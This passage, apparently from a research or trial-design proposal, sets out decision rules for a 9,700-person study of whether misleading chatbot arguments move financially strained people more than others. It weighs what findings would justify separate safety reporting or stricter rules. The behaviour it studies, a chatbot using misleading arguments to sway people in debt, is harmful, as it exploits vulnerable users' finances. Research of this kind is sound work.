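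The trial would give the clearest reason to act if misleading arguments moved financially strained people at least 0.09 SD further than others, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. Developers should then report their safety tests separately for people in debt, and regulators should set stricter rules for financial advice to them. If only accurate arguments moved strained people further, restricting what chatbots can tell them would do more harm than good. If the trial found no gap in overall susceptibility, it could still rule out a gap of 0.09 SD, because the margin of error with 9,700 people would be about 0.045 SD. A trial with a few hundred people could not rule out a gap that small.
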